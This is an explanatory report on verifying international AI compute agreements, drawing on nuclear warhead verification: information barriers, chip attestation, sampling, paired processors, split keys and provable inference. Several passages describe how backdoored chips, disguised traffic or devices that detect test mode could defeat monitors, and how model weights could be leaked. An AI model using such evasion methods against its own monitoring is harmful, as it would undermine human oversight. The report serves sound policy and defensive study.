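The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, bases its detection goals on what a state would need to make a bomb rather than on the size of the state's stockpile. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. Its "timeliness goal" sets how quickly inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing, based loosely on how long a state would take to turn it into a weapon.

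| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

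The agency has also traditionally planned for a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wants high assurance and 20 per cent where it will accept low assurance, and it tries to keep false alarms to 5 per cent or less.

These numbers leave gaps. A state that stole plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could have weapon parts before the next one. Measurement error is a problem too. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, they must ignore any apparent loss below 1.64 standard errors. For a real loss to exceed that threshold 90 per cent of the time, it has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore

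(1.64 + 1.28) × 80 kg = 234 kg,

or about 29 significant quantities. This is one reason the agency also uses cameras and seals.

The same arithmetic applies to measuring a data centre's power use. If inspectors could estimate the number of chips doing undeclared work in a 100,000-chip data centre with a standard error of 2,000, they could reliably detect undeclared work on about 5,800 chips or more. They would catch a training run on 10,000 chips, but not a few chips leaking data.

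### A training run and a leak

For a trust anchor, the standard depends on three quantities: the size of the violation that matters, the time inspectors need to detect it and the time a government needs to respond. Verification is adequate if, for every violation large enough to matter,

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. Each week inspectors pick 20 at random and use their own equipment to compare each chip's power use and network traffic with its attestations. Assume for now that this comparison always exposes a compromised chip. A forbidden training run needs 900,000 chip-days, so 10,000 chips could finish it in 90 days and 50,000 in 18. A stolen model takes up one terabyte, roughly Barnett's figure for the leading open models, and is sent out over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. All the figures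 except the model's size are invented.

| Violation | Compromised chips | Time until it pays off | Likely time to detect | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow training run | 10,000 | 90 days | Within 3 weeks | 69 days |
| Fast training run | 50,000 | 18 days | Within 1 week | 11 days |
| Leaked model | 1 | About 2 hours | About 96 years on average | None |

The slow run is the easiest to stop. The inspectors have an 88 per cent chance of finding it each week and a 99.8 per cent chance of finding it within three weeks. A much worse method would also be adequate. If a comparison exposed only one compromised chip in ten, the inspectors would still have an 80 per cent chance of finding the run within eight weeks, leaving more than a month to respond.

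The fast run is harder to stop, even though it is easier to detect. Inspectors would almost certainly find it in the first week, but a government that needed a month to act would be too late. In that case, whether verification is adequate depends on how quickly the government can respond, and a better trust anchor would help very little.

The standard of adequate verification gives almost no help against the leak of a model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would be spread over at least 13 of them. To leak the whole model, a single compromised chip might have to get the rest from its neighbours or hold the key that decrypts it. But even 13 compromised chips out of 100,000 are very hard to find by sampling. After a leak, no response can make the model secret again. Barnett calls verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves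 copies on many chips.

The host has to prevent a leak instead of waiting to detect it. It could limit how much data leaves the building, as Baker and colleagues suggest for monitoring devices. At one megabit per second, the same model would take about 93 days to leave, a timescale similar to that of the slow training run.

Many violations fall between these cases. Barnett notes that a model trained on 100,000 GPUs may run on only a few, so a ban on using a dangerous model is much harder to verify than a ban on training one. Barnett also cites estimates that, as algorithms improve, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has hardly changed.

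Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop a fixed level of ability from spreading forever. They would use verification to monitor the newest and most powerful systems, giving governments time to prepare defences before weaker actors can build the same thing. Such a treaty would need its thresholds revised often.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues also argue that no single component of a verification system has to be certain. Each of their six layers is meant to be able to verify a large-scale agreement by itself once fully developed. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months.

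| Layer | How it works | If the AI chips have backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | Fails, because the suspect chips produce the records |
| Network taps | Separate devices log a sample of the traffic between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Partly survives, though a chip could disguise its traffic |
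| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use, heat or radio emissions, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work | Measurements survive, but re-runs on the same type of chip may not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report violations in confidence | Survives |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Survives |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Largely survives |

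Each layer has to check that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat needs to get past only one of these four checks, so the system is only as strong as its weakest check. Six excellent ways of monitoring known chips would not reveal a secret data centre if the system had no way of finding hidden chips.

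Backdoored chips would do the most subtle damage in the third layer. An inspector who re-ran part of a training run on another Nvidia chip might trigger the same backdoor and get the same false result. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on chips the inspector trusts, or modelling how the suspect chip should perform. The inspector could also simulate the chip in software, but an expert they interviewed put the computing overhead at around 10,000-fold, so this would work only for tiny samples. The electronics in the sensors and taps would need checking too.

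The layers that rely on people don't depend on the chips, but they work less well when fewer people know about a violation. The published lists of contributors have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a government could limit a violation to a small, carefully watched group, and such a group could do more as AI takes over more of the research. The state that planted a backdoor in the chips might also threaten potential whistleblowers, so these layers are not fully independent of that state.

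Some invented odds illustrate how much protection would be left. Suppose each layer has a 50 per cent chance of missing a large hidden training run. If their failures are independent, all six miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time. Now suppose the chips are backdoored, so that the first layer always misses the run and the next two miss it 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all six miss it rises to

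1 × 0.8² × 0.5³ = 8 per cent.

The inspectors would still catch the run 92 per cent of the time.

Small violations are harder to catch. Baker and colleagues think that only the chips' own security features and network taps might catch the small-scale use of a powerful model. Such use would involve too few people for the human layers to detect it reliably, and it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. If the chips were backdoored, only the taps would be left, and assuming the same odds, they would catch the violation 20 per cent of the time. Six layers can therefore make up for an untrustworthy trust anchor when the violation is large, but inspectors still depend heavily on the anchor to catch small violations.

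### Satellites and telemetry

One objection is that arms control worked because each superpower could watch the other with satellites it had built itself. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* contrasts satellite photographs with telemetry, the readings that a missile radios to the ground during a test. The Soviet Union could have stopped a satellite taking pictures only by attacking it or hiding weapons under elaborate camouflage. But telemetry came from the Soviet Union's own missiles, so it could encrypt the signals, and it began doing so in the mid-1970s. The 1979 SALT II treaty banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the two sides argued for years about what that meant.

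An attestation has the same weakness as telemetry, because it comes from equipment the other side supplied. It may be even less reliable, because Soviet engineers needed true readings to improve their missiles, while someone running a forbidden workload does not need a true attestation.

But arms control verification moved beyond satellites. Woolf writes that the INF Treaty let each side station permanent monitors outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. The 1991 START treaty then banned the encryption of telemetry and required the two sides to exchange telemetry tapes and the information needed to interpret them. Governments accepted evidence from a rival's equipment when they could check it against other sources.

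AI inspectors would also have some independent sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. But satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore consider methods that need no cooperation to be of limited use for checking computations. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious work on specialised hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Satellites are a good answer to the fear of hidden data centres, but the two sides would still need instruments they both accepted to check what happens inside known ones. The need for such instruments caused long disputes in nuclear verification.

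### Time to respond

The INF Treaty shows how slow a response can be. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States learned of Russian misconduct only after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records that American officials raised the alleged violation repeatedly from 2013. Russia denied any violation and reportedly began deploying the forbidden missile. The United States withdrew in August 2019, about six years after it first complained. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, had already argued that enforcement was harder and more important than verification.

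AI may leave far less time. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress without another large training run. He also thinks nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a government could not be sure how many weeks it had.

The best reply is to make the agreement apply earlier and decide on the response in advance. If the treaty forbids training a dangerous model, inspectors have the whole training run to catch it. The treaty could also treat a false attestation or a refused inspection as a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were computing before anyone acted. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues list milder steps: a request for clarification, then investigations, temporary pauses and finally partial penalties. Each step takes time, so a treaty would need a deadline for each.

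Cutting the power would be the quickest remedy. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can switch off all the chips in a facility from a single point, but the operator may be the one cheating. If the operator refused to cut the power, the refusal would be obvious, but the relying state would have to fall back on sanctions, force or a training run of its own. Sanctions are unlikely to work within the 11 days that the fast run allows. So the standard can cover large training runs only if governments prepare a response that works within days.

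### When suspicion is enough

An agreement could fail over a sound chip if the relying state thought the chip was probably compromised. Barnett lists this among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, since a high enough perceived chance that the monitoring can be subverted could undermine verification even if no method of subverting it exists. A state could also invent such a suspicion to get out of a treaty it no longer wanted, and the other side would have no way to disprove it.

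The Cold War suggests that suspicion need not prevent agreement. In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a long list of alleged Soviet violations. Less than four years later he signed the INF Treaty with the same government, after obtaining much more intrusive inspections. But good verification did not guarantee agreement. In *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, published in Aviation Week & Space Technology, Senator Barry Goldwater said that SALT II was adequately verifiable and that he would vote against it anyway.

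Barnett classifies subverted monitoring as a reversible problem, because states that stopped trusting it could turn to more disruptive options. They could demand to see everything the chips were running. As a last resort, they could power the chips down and let their rivals' inspectors confirm that the chips were off. The inspectors could check the power supply themselves, without relying on anything a chip reported. But both sides would lose the use of their AI systems, possibly because of a suspected backdoor that did not exist.

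## How nuclear hosts and inspectors tried to trust the same instrument

Cold War treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors could count. Checking that a country is dismantling warheads is harder, because inspectors have to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead and not a dummy. A radiation detector can do this, but its full readings would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how it is arranged. No nuclear power will show a rival this information, so since the late 1980s American laboratories have worked on information barriers, instruments that measure a secret object out of sight and show the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green light for pass or a red one for fail.

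Both sides then depend on the same instrument. The host fears that it will leak the design, and the inspector fears that it will show a green light regardless of what it measures. A shared trust anchor in an AI data centre would raise the same two fears, so the nuclear case is its closest precedent.

### Certification and authentication

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) defines a separate check for each side. In certification, the host checks that the instrument releases no secrets, and in authentication, the inspector checks that its results reflect the true state of the object.

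The host and the inspector each want to be the last to handle the instrument, so their checks conflict. The inspector would like to see the raw readings, then take the instrument home and open it up. But the readings are secret, and the instrument may still hold them afterwards. If the inspector supplies the instrument, the host will want to examine it in private first, by methods it won't disclose. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that a host that rejected the instrument might neither explain why nor give it back. If the host accepted it, the inspector would have to make sure that nobody had altered it during the examination.

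The host's requirements usually prevail over the inspector's. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) explains that the host provides the equipment even when both sides design it, because anything used in a nuclear facility must meet the host's safety and security rules. The inspector's main protections are that it can veto the design and that, under a reciprocal treaty, the two sides will later swap roles.

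Even repairs put the two checks in conflict. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, report that two early American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid the diagnostic readings. Engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes. One remedy was to show error codes only to the host, but then the inspector would need proof that the host couldn't use that access to tamper.

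### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a six-year effort to work out how the agency could permanently monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Some of the plutonium's properties, such as its shape and exact composition, would still be classified.

The experts settled on three yes-or-no questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade (with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239), and whether its mass exceeds an agreed threshold. They then wrote a joint specification for an instrument, the AVNG, which would measure these properties with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter.

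Langner and colleagues describe features meant to satisfy both sides. The computers would have no hard drives, and their software would sit in memory that nobody could rewrite. If anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement, a watchdog circuit would cut the power and erase the data. For the inspector, the instrument would also have an open mode that displayed all its readings on unclassified plutonium, because a security shell that never opens is hard to authenticate, as MacArthur (2000) pointed out. The measuring computer would receive no signal indicating which mode was on. Otherwise, its software could be written to give correct readings only in open mode, much as Volkswagen's diesel engines met emissions limits only during tests.

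The experts discussed who should build the instrument. If the IAEA built it, the host's review might take 18 months. They thought it more workable for the host to build several copies and for the IAEA to take one away to examine and seal the rest. They had not settled the matter when the initiative ended in 2002.

### A green light at Los Alamos

American scientists had meanwhile tried an information barrier on a real weapon component. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, Russian officials watched the test at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on 16 August 2000. The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings on display. The instrument then measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, checking six properties, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. Afterwards, the Russians chose one of the unclassified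 samples to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the lights gave a consistent answer.

The barrier kept the pit's classified details hidden, but it doesn't seem to have convinced the visitors. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Professor Alex Glaser recalls a Russian inspector's remark that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. The story is second-hand and Glaser dates the visit only to the early 2000s, but it probably refers to this demonstration. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) know of only one case in which an American barrier was certified for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, and they say the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

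### A Russian instrument with American observers

The next attempt, the AVNG, reversed the roles. The United States paid for the instrument, and a Russian weapons institute, VNIIEF, built it in the closed city of Sarov (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). In June 2009 VNIIEF demonstrated the finished instrument to American observers.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke et al., 2010) describes how the observers stayed in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the morning's work by telephone and watched a video of it in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They also phoned at moments they chose and asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

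The instrument gave the right answer every time. A 3.5-kilogram piece of weapons-grade plutonium passed all three tests. Pieces that were too light or contained too much plutonium-240 failed, as did an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. On the last day the operators disguised a test sample as a classified one and measured it in secure mode, then opened doors and cut the power to confirm that the system would shut itself down.

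A baggage tag can show that a video is recent, but not that the lights depend on the plutonium. The observers had better evidence because they could choose the next sample and knew the machine. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Americans had followed the machine's design for years and recognised all its components. The test plutonium was Russian too, though American experts had reviewed the data from its acceptance tests. Thron and colleagues, who include Russian scientists, don't claim certainty. They say authentication builds confidence in layers, which is close to the reasoning behind adequate verification.

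Luke concludes that adversaries can design an instrument together, but that it takes a great deal of work. MacArthur and colleagues say more cautiously that the project explored some of the problems of joint development but was not a full example of it.

### Choosing among identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets the host have the last private look while giving the inspector a real check:

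1. The two sides design the instrument together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the visit, and one or more to take home. The two sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspector tests the copies at home in any way it likes, including taking them apart.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the visit, then use it.

No secret object has been near the copies that leave the country, so they have no secrets to leak.

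Suppose the host makes ten copies and rigs r of them, and the inspector takes one home and always recognises a rigged copy. The host gets away with cheating only if the copy used for the visit is rigged and the one taken home is clean. The chance of that is

(r ÷ 10) × ((10 − r) ÷ 9).

The host does best by rigging five copies, which gives it a 28 per cent chance of success. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host does best by rigging two, and its chance falls to 13 per cent. A treaty might need only a few instruments, so the inspector's odds are much better than when sampling one chip in 1,000.

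As with chip sampling, random selection doesn't help against a backdoor that the inspector can't recognise. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that taking random selection to extremes could be cumbersome and expensive, and that how it would work in practice is poorly understood. For example, the inspector has to keep track of the chosen copy inside the host's facility.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

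Britain and Norway have worked together since 2007 on verifying warhead dismantlement, according to Mykkeltveit (2012). Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners had to protect British secrets and prevent the spread of weapons knowledge. They built two prototypes to a joint design, one in each country, from standard commercial parts. The first was built to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for bomb material. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that a later device was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. It used a simple 8-bit processor, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams.

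The first design was modular so that the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. An inspector would most want to see that module, because it determines whether the result is green or red.

The British-Norwegian initiative showed that a state without nuclear weapons could help design and build an information barrier. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do this together, since Britain and Norway are NATO allies. Glaser thinks the design, like earlier ones, became too complex for anyone to understand completely.

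### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics as simple as possible. They built their barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s.

The 6502 has very little room to hide anything. It has 4,237 transistors, and an H100 has about 19 million times as many. The 6502's 8-micrometre technology is nearly 300 times coarser than that of the 28 nm chip in the German imaging tests, so an ordinary optical microscope can show its circuitry. Enthusiasts have worked out the complete circuit from photographs and rebuilt it transistor by transistor.

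The 6502's age is also an attraction, because a manufacturer in 1980 could not have planned a backdoor for an instrument that nobody would design for almost 40 years. But this argument applies only to chips that are actually that old. A company still makes the 6502, and a forger could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying the chip to compare it with the known circuit, or finding a way to confirm its age.

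Their prototype compares an object's gamma rays with a template, a set of readings from an object that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts 262,144 gamma-ray counts by energy, which takes two to three minutes, and merges them into 12 bands. It then calculates

χ² = sum over the bands of (M − T)² ÷ T,

where M is the number of counts in a band and T is the number in the template. The higher the total, the worse the match.

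For example, a template might have values of 100, 50 and 25 in three bands. A reading of 104, 48 and 23 scores 16/100 + 4/50 + 4/25, or 0.4. A reading of 90, 70 and 15 scores 100/100 + 400/50 + 100/25, or 13. If the two sides had agreed to fail anything above 5, the first object would pass and the second would fail.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device on laboratory sources, using cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 added as the false one. The device measured each item 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. It also distinguished gamma-ray energies about as well as a modern system. Its program is around 4,000 bytes, short enough for an inspector to read in full. According to Princeton Engineering, the design costs about $250.

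Old electronics solve only part of the problem, because the cards that connect the detector to the computer contain other parts, including a commercial high-voltage module and the chip that turns each pulse into a number. If someone rigged that chip, even a 6502 that nobody had tampered with would process false readings.

The template needs protecting too. Glaser and colleagues would store it on a punched card, which a simple electromechanical device can read. The instrument would display a hash of the card, so the inspector could confirm at each visit that the host was using the same card without learning what was on it. The host would fill 208 of the card's 512 bits with arbitrary padding, to stop anyone from finding the template by trying values until one gave the right hash. The two sides could also lay a mask over the card to reveal chosen holes. Glaser and colleagues illustrated the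 idea with 2017 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, a real bomb material.

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Glaser and colleagues wrote the following year that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier.

### Technology or politics

No treaty between the United States and Russia had required an information barrier for checking each other's warheads, so the two governments never had to decide whether to accept one. Neither had done so, which some recent writing on AI treaties describes as never agreeing on a chip both could trust.

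American and Russian experts wrote a joint specification, and the Russians built an instrument to it. *Progress of the AVNG System* (2005) lists a DSPECPLUS, a gamma-ray spectrometer sold by the American firm Ortec, among the instrument's parts. If the finished version kept that part, Russia certified an instrument containing American electronics to protect its own secrets. The shielded room around the instrument would have stopped those electronics from sending anything out. The two countries also used neutron detectors under the New START treaty, but only to confirm that objects were not nuclear, so there was no warhead design to protect.

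The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations halted the work. Russia's ambassador to the IAEA had tried and failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate. The Americans also wanted to submit whole pits for monitoring, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls. Russia had broken off earlier talks on warhead openness in 1995, saying it needed to review its policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons*.

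It's less clear that the technology would have worked. The initiative's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, but the initiative's participants were also declaring their own task complete. Mayhew says the debate about authenticating the equipment was still going on when the initiative ended, but expects that it only needed more time.

Kütt and Glaser, by contrast, blame distrust of the hardware and software for keeping such measurements out of arms control, though they were also proposing a replacement. The record doesn't settle whether Russia or the United States would have accepted the other's instrument if their leaders had wanted a treaty.

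Leaders may not want one soon. New START expired in February 2026, and the American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said the treaty's expiry forces the United States to move beyond older arms-control concepts, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026).

### From warheads to data centres

The most useful idea for AI is to restrict what the instrument can output. Suppose a sealed device in a data centre reported only pass or fail, once an hour. Even if a rival had built it, it could leak at most 24 bits a day through those reports, and would take about 900 million years to send out a one-terabyte model. The host would still have to shield the device to block any other transmissions. Together, these measures would largely remove the host's fear of spying, but they wouldn't address the inspector's fear of false reports.

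Inspectors could test the device in open mode, running workloads they chose with every reading on display, then use the same device in secure mode on the host's secret work. They would have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because they could invent a new test workload each time, whereas plutonium samples are scarce and belong to the host. The test would work only if the device could not detect which mode it was in.

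A vintage processor could check power use or a tiny sample of network traffic, but not all the traffic on a fast link. The Apple IIe prototype takes about 50 microseconds to record a one-byte reading, so it can handle at most 20,000 bytes a second. A fast data-centre link carries 400 gigabits, or 50 billion bytes, a second, which the prototype would take 29 days to read. Measuring a rack's power use 1,000 times a second would be well within its limits. Simplicity can't make an AI chip trustworthy, however, because the chip needs its billions of transistors to do its job.

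A chip's age is also a weaker reason to trust it for AI verification. A chip made in 2010 predates any plan to verify AI treaties, but governments were already planting backdoors for general spying. Its age therefore reassures an inspector who fears it was rigged to falsify AI reports more than it reassures a host who fears leaks.

The slow pace may be the hardest part of the precedent to improve. The experts began work on their instruments in December 1997, and the Russians demonstrated the AVNG eleven and a half years later. Luke thought this much too long and blamed staff turnover, budgets and policymakers for some of the delay. At that pace, a jointly built checking device would have to work with AI chips that nobody had designed when the project began. A power meter could probably do that, but a device that depended on the internal details of one Nvidia chip would be out of date before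 both sides approved it.

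## Combining chips from rival states

The nuclear laboratories spent decades trying to build one instrument that both sides could trust. Some researchers in chip security and AI verification instead assume that any single supplier may be corrupt, and arrange the chips so that one corrupt supplier can do little harm.

### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing processors if rival blocs can't agree on a shared design. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own security processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Aarne and Petrie leave the engineering details open, but think buyers could tolerate overhead rising from, say, 5 to 10 per cent.

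Suppose an American data centre runs a forbidden training job, and the American processor in each machine is corrupt:

1. Both processors receive the same record of what the AI chip is doing.
2. The American processor reports permitted work, and the Chinese one reports forbidden work.
3. The reports don't match, so the machine locks.

Pairing processors protects against a corrupt checker, but the record they check must still come from a reliable source. If the AI chip is corrupt and gives both processors the same false record, they will approve it even if both are honest.

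If the Chinese processor is the corrupt one, it can't get a false report past the American processor, but it handles the host's data and might leak some of it by radio or through its power use. It can also lock the machine at any time by making a false report.

| Aim of the attack | One processor is corrupt | Both are corrupt and their makers collude |
|---|---|---|
| False report | Fails, because the machine locks | Succeeds |
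| Stealing secrets | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Shutdown | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Aarne and Petrie add that countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they were confident that the blocs would not collude. This argument holds for false reports, but a third country that hosted these machines would still have to worry that either government could spy on it or shut the machines down.

Adding a third processor and a majority vote would prevent any one maker from forcing a shutdown. The Boeing 777's main flight computer uses this kind of vote. But the third processor would also add another place where secrets could leak.

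### Splitting a secret between chips

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to protect a secret key by splitting it into shares held by different chips. Suppose the key is 34, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 99. Three chips hold the shares 37, 85 and 12, which add up to 134, or 34 after wrapping round. Someone who steals 37 and 85 learns nothing about the key, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different key.

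In their device, the chips never put the key together, even when they create it. Each chip picks a random share x and publishes x × G, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve. Adding the published points gives the public key:

x₁G + x₂G + x₃G = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)G.

A corrupt chip could wait for the others' points and then choose its own to control the total. To prevent this, every chip first sends a hash of its point, and reveals the point only after all the chips have exchanged hashes. When the device later decrypts or signs something, each chip does part of the calculation with its own share.

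Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart-card chips. Decryption took about 119 milliseconds, and using ten chips instead of one added less than 1 per cent because the chips work in parallel. After some preparation, signing took about 517 milliseconds regardless of the number of chips. Creating a key was slower, and each extra chip added about 90 milliseconds. Divided into 40 groups of three, the board made 77 signatures a second, enough to sign an hourly report from each of 100,000 GPUs.

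The designer also chooses how many chips must take part in signing. If any k of a group's t chips can sign together, the key stays secure even if k − 1 chips are corrupt, and the group can still sign if t − k chips do not take part.

| Chips in the group | Chips needed to sign | Corrupt chips the key survives | Refusals the group survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
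| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With only an American and a Chinese chip, a treaty could protect against theft or refusal, but not both. Adding a chip from a neutral country and requiring any two of the three would protect against both, unless the neutral country helped one side.

This makes it practical for two states to share control of a firmware signing key. It would not work nearly as well for running an AI model. Signing with a split key needs little communication, but chips that held shares of a model's weights would have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, which would be far slower.

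### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Many governments can make simple chips but not advanced ones. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues give the example of India, whose chip technology was then 25 years behind the best. They propose that such a state buy a fast chip from a foundry it distrusts and check that chip's computations with a slow chip it makes itself.

This saves effort only if checking an answer is easier than working it out. Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in running an AI model, shows how that can be. Suppose a fast chip multiplies two matrices, W and X, and returns Y. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

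W × (X × r) = Y × r.

If each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications and the test takes 300 million. A wrong Y will almost certainly fail the test if the fast chip can't predict r. But Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample* that the checker has to see the matrices, and a host would not show a rival its model's weights.

Wahby and colleagues use a more general method for long calculations. The slow chip sends unpredictable queries about each stage, working back from the output, and the answers must be consistent with each other and match the known input. Preparing the answers takes a lot of computation. In earlier systems it took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself, and usually more than 10 million times as much.

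The method can still be worthwhile because old chips are so inefficient. Wahby and colleagues simulated a trusted chip with 350-nanometre features checking an untrusted one with 7-nanometre features. On large calculations of two suitable types, the pair did two to three times better than the trusted chip alone. But the untrusted chip's technology had to be more than a decade ahead of the trusted chip's, and the calculation had to suit the method. They did not manufacture the chips.

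### Proofs for AI models

Until recently, such methods were far from practical for AI models. *DiFR* (2025) calls proofs of this kind impractical for production. It cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters.

A year later, these proofs are much closer to practical. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens a second on one H100, without revealing the weights. That is nearly 300,000 times the 2025 rate, although the comparison is rough because FlashProve works in large batches. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,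 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the computation needed to run the model.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. Solberg's system, Sable, proves every token of a reply. It takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment to them can cover at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit and skips parts of the model that a request doesn't use.

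An overhead of 95 times is manageable if inspectors ask for few proofs. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 9.5 per cent to the host's computing load, and proving one in 10,000 would add about 1 per cent. Lim and Yong also sample within a single calculation. They divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. If only one part was false, the chance of catching it was under 2 per cent, so inspectors would need about 160 such audits to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

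Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes up to 130.6 seconds to prove that a model of up to 13 billion parameters processed 512 training tokens. At that speed, proving ten trillion tokens one batch after another would take about 80,000 years, so inspectors could check only a tiny sample.

A proof appeals to a relying state because it needs no trust anchor. The host can produce the proof on any chip, and a false proof will fail the check. Sable's proofs take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one core of an ordinary processor, and the relying state could use its own.

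But the proof covers a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original about 86 per cent of the time, so a treaty would have to require the host to run the simplified version for its users. The proof also doesn't show what else the data centre was doing.

### Letting both sides see the same light

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, advises against trying to build AI chips that two rivals can both trust. Instead, each side would trust only chips it made itself, and would check whatever the other side's chips sent out. Cankaya treats proofs as a "plan B" until they mature.

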